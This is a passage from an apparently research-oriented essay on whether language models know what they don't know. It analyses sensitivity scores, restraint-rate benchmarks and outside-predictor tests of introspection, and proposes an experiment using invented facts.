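where *θ* stands for the parameters, *εᵢ* is the noise added to copy *i*, *Fᵢ* is that copy's score compared with the average, *N* is the number of copies and *α* sets the size of the step. The point for a right answer that the model disclaims is there for a reason. Without it, a model could score well by answering everything wrongly and claiming to know nothing.

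The table shows some of the results on TriviaQA. Here *h* is the share of wrongly answered questions that the model says it can't answer, and *f* the share of correctly answered ones. Both are calculated from the published rates:

| Model | Accuracy | *h* | *f* | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2** | 85% | 23% | 5% | 0.94 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 93% | 47% | 16% | 0.95 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 93% | 12% | 3% | 0.68 |
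| **Qwen 2.5 1.5B** | 43% | 50% | 42% | 0.20 |
| **Qwen 2.5 1.5B, trained** | 42% | 77% | 42% | 0.93 |
| **Qwen 2.5 3B** | 36% | 85% | 77% | 0.29 |
| **Qwen 2.5 3B, trained** | 51% | 69% | 29% | 1.02 |
| **Qwen 2.5 7B** | 50% | 76% | 52% | 0.64 |
| **Qwen 2.5 7B, trained** | 61% | 53% | 19% | 0.94 |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have almost the same sensitivity, but Claude disclaims about twice as large a share of the answers it gets wrong, and three times as large a share of those it gets right. A simple count of matching replies would not show this difference. Gemini 3 Flash's claims matched its results on 90.7% of questions, but it would have scored 92.7% by always saying "yes", and the other two commercial models would also have scored higher that way.

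The results also bear on whether models that know more are better at recognizing their gaps. Before training, sensitivity rose with size among the three Qwen models. After training, it was about the same in all three, although the largest answered 61% of the questions correctly and the smallest 42%. The trained models also did about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which knows far more. The larger Qwen models may therefore have started ahead because they made better use of the signal they had, which training could teach the smaller ones to do. This comparison isn't quite fair to the most knowledgeable models, because the few questions they miss are probably among the hardest to recognize as unknown.

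But the training doesn't require self-knowledge. A model can learn to answer "no" to "do you know the answer?" whenever the question looks hard. The invented test at the start of this section shows that this can give a *d′* well above 1. Park and colleagues discuss this problem and show that their method also works on other question sets and in other languages. However, the model could still be relying on how hard a question looks in those other languages, because questions about obscure people look hard in every language.

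Park and colleagues ran an experiment that could have settled whether the model relies on how familiar names are. They trained the smallest Qwen model on half the questions and answers in a set about fictional events, then applied ESMA using only real trivia. The fictional events couldn't have appeared in pretraining, so the familiarity of their names should not have helped the model. Its *d′* on the fictional questions was 0.20 after the fictional training alone and 0.65 after ESMA. Park and colleagues conclude that the model refers to its internal states.

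The other published figures undermine this conclusion. After ESMA, the model got 51.09% of the fictional questions right, so if it had always said "no" when asked whether it knew the answer, its claims would have matched its results 48.91% of the time. They matched 48.97% of the time. With a *d′* of 0.65, that is possible only if it said "yes" to fewer than one in 500 questions. The increase therefore seems to come from a handful of "yes" replies. Even if it had said "yes" more often, it might have been recognizing questions it had seen in training, since the researchers trained it on questions paired with answers.

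The researchers also tested a prompt, never used in ESMA, that tells the model to reply "I don't know" if it doesn't know the answer. The share of matching replies rose for all three Qwen models, from 60% to 78% for the middle one. The models are therefore less likely to have learned only how to respond to one wording, though part of the rise could come from a change in how readily they decline to answer.

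### Varying the reason for not knowing

A model may lack an answer because the subject doesn't exist, the event happened after its training, the fact is too obscure, or someone removed the fact from a document. A model that recognizes all four cases is less likely to depend on one superficial cue, as Qwen3-1.7B seemed to when it declined only questions about events after its training.

Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, wrote 750 questions of each kind and put them to 14 models. A program sorted the replies into refusals, hedged answers, plain right answers and plain wrong ones. The restraint rate is the share of replies that were refusals or hedged answers:

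| Model | Restraint rate |
|---|---|
| **Claude 4.5 Haiku** | 86% |
| **Claude 3 Haiku** | 86% |
| **Claude 5 Sonnet** | 74% |
| **DeepSeek V4** | 57% |
| **GPT-4o** | 38% |
| **GPT-5.4-mini** | 28% |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 28% |

Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, held back three times as often as the much newer GPT-5.4-mini. All four Claude models held back more often than any of the ten other models. Anthropic's training would explain this much more easily than how much the models know, though the study didn't test that explanation.

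Models that scored well on invented subjects also scored well on later events and obscure facts, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.95. These scores combine restraint, avoidance of false answers and calibration. Scores on the documents with missing values were almost unrelated to the others. Amazon's Nova Pro ranked first on the documents but tenth on invented subjects, while Claude 4 Sonnet ranked eleventh on the documents but first on invented subjects. Noticing that a document lacks a value may be a different skill from noticing a gap in one's own knowledge. This is uncertain because, with only 14 models, the correlations for documents could be moderately positive or negative.

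General caution could also explain the high correlations. A cautious model will hold back on invented subjects, later events and obscure facts even if it can't tell what it knows. A model that declined all 3,000 questions would have a perfect restraint rate, so ruling this out requires questions of the same kinds that the model can answer. Şenol and colleagues included such questions only for the fourth kind, documents with a missing value, by putting the value back. On 95.8% of these pairs, models held back when the value was missing and gave it correctly when it was there, so they weren't refusing by habit.

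The obscure facts are also a poor test of ignorance, because the models gave plain, correct answers to 23.6% of those questions. The researchers chose the facts because they were rare and, unlike Simhi and colleagues, did not check what each model knew.

The sorting program's errors also make the results less certain. Two people who sorted a sample of 560 replies agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.91, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The program's kappa against the final human labels was only 0.41 for the four categories and 0.67 for the simpler split between holding back and answering. It missed many hedged answers, which lowered the measured restraint rates by 14 points on average, and by less for Claude models than for the others. This error is too small to explain the gap of nearly 60 points between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.4-mini, but it could easily change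 the order of models with similar scores.

The researchers also asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after each reply, and to report 0 if they had given no answer. The typical model reported 0 after only about a third of its refusals. Two Claude models often reported 95 or more after refusing, perhaps because they were confident that declining was right. So a rating can describe confidence in the decision to decline instead of in an answer, and averaging both kinds of rating would make a cautious model look badly calibrated.

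### Comparing the model with an outside predictor

If a model only judges how hard a question looks, another model should be able to judge that equally well. One test is to train a model to predict which questions it will get right, using a record of its past results, and to train a second, equally capable model on the same record to predict the first model's results. Both are given the question, so if the first model predicts better on new questions, it must be using information that the second doesn't have.

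According to Ackerman, *Looking Inward* (Binder and colleagues, 2024) and *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song and colleagues, 2025) both define introspection by contrasting what only the model can know about itself with what an outsider can know. Binder and colleagues found that leading models could be fine-tuned to predict how they would respond to hypothetical prompts. Predicting a response is closer to the Second Chance Game than to admitting ignorance, so a model that can do it may still fail to notice that it lacks a fact.

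One model's results on factual questions can predict another's surprisingly well. In *HACK*, Llama 3.1 8B consistently got 66% of the TriviaQA questions right, and Gemma 2 9B got 67%. In a typical pair of models, both consistently got right 82% of the questions that at least one of them did. If that figure applies to this pair, Gemma consistently got right about 91% of the questions that Llama did, and only 21% of the others.

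One could therefore predict Llama's gaps without examining Llama, by putting each question to Gemma and declining whenever Gemma fails. This rule would decline 79% of the questions that Llama can't reliably answer and 9% of those it can, giving a *d′* of about 2.1. The result for Natural Questions is also about 2.1. On TriviaQA, none of Park and colleagues' models reached half that *d′* when predicting its own results.

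So a model could recognize most of its gaps using only a general sense of what similar models tend to know. That may be why Cheng and colleagues found that training Llama 2 on labels made from Mistral's answers improved its sensitivity nearly as much as training it on labels made from its own. This ability would still be useful to people who rely on the model, because they care whether a refusal is accurate, not how the model arrived at it.

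A positive result on this test is more convincing than a negative one. If a model predicts itself better than an equally capable outsider does, it has some access to its own knowledge. A model that does no better may still be consulting its own knowledge, because the outsider can do well by consulting a very similar store of facts. The test is most informative on questions where the two models' knowledge differs, and ordinary trivia has few of them. Kazei's comparison of internal activity with the best classifier based on the question avoids this problem, but it only shows what a researcher can read inside a model, which the model may not use.

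### A proposed experiment

A researcher could use invented facts to control exactly where two models' knowledge differs. The experiment proposed below would do this and also separate the four explanations for why a model admits ignorance: copied phrases, recognition of names, knowledge of the topic, and a trained threshold.

A researcher would invent 120 topics, such as towns with their own rulers, buildings and trades, and train a small model on texts about them. Forty topics would have 10 facts each in the training texts, forty would have 100, and forty would have 1,000. Every fact would appear equally often and in several wordings, so that the model learned facts about large topics no better than facts about small ones.

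Each topic would also have 20 test facts. One copy of the model would learn ten of them and a second copy would learn the other ten, counted among the 10, 100 or 1,000 facts each copy learns. Each test question would then be answerable for only one copy, so any difference between known and unknown questions could not be due to how hard they look. The test questions would use wordings that neither copy had seen, so that the model could not rely on recognizing a question instead of knowing the answer.

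In half the topics of each size, the texts would contain many professions of ignorance like those of the Chinese courtiers, but placed before facts that the text then states, so the phrases would not show which facts are missing. Researchers could train more copies of the model with the phrases in the other half of the topics instead.

Finally, the researcher would test each copy before and after training it to decline to answer. The training would use questions that are not in the test, labelled according to the model's own errors. Before every test, the researcher would run a round in which the model had to answer, to find out which facts it had learned.

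If each explanation were the only one at work, it would predict the following:

| Explanation | As topics grow | Where texts profess ignorance | After training to decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Copied phrases** | No change | More admissions, on learned and held-out facts alike | Admissions still follow the phrases |
| **Recognition** | Fewer admissions on held-out facts; *h* and *f* fall together | No change | Admissions still fall as topics grow |
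| **Topic knowledge** | *d′* rises | No change | *d′* still rises as topics grow |
| **Threshold** | No change | No change | *h* and *f* rise together; *d′* stays the same |

The design varies topic size, phrases and training independently, so it allows for more than one explanation to be true. Topic size alone can't fully separate recognition from knowledge, because a town with 1,000 facts is also named far more often in the training text. Adding a few towns would help, each with only 10 facts but many sentences that mention its name and state nothing of interest. The model should treat these towns like the large topics if recognition matters, and like the small ones if knowledge matters.

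The facts in a topic would also need to fit together, so that a model could tell when one is missing. If a ruler is missing from a dated list, for example, there is a gap in the years. A model couldn't tell from a thousand unrelated facts about a town that another was missing. Prato and colleagues' diaries had no gaps of this kind.

With forty topics of each size, one copy would get 400 questions about held-out facts per size. That is enough to measure a refusal rate to within about 5 percentage points if the rate is the same for every topic, though it probably varies somewhat. A bigger problem is that a model may almost never decline to answer before it has been trained to, leaving too few refusals to compare. The researcher could then measure the probability that the model's reply begins with "I don't know", which can change even when the model never writes those words.

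Facts added by fine-tuning may also behave differently from facts learned in pretraining, where they are scattered among billions of words on other subjects. Mixing the invented texts into the pretraining data of a small model would be a better test. Chen and colleagues' model took ten hours to train, so a dozen versions would take less than a week.
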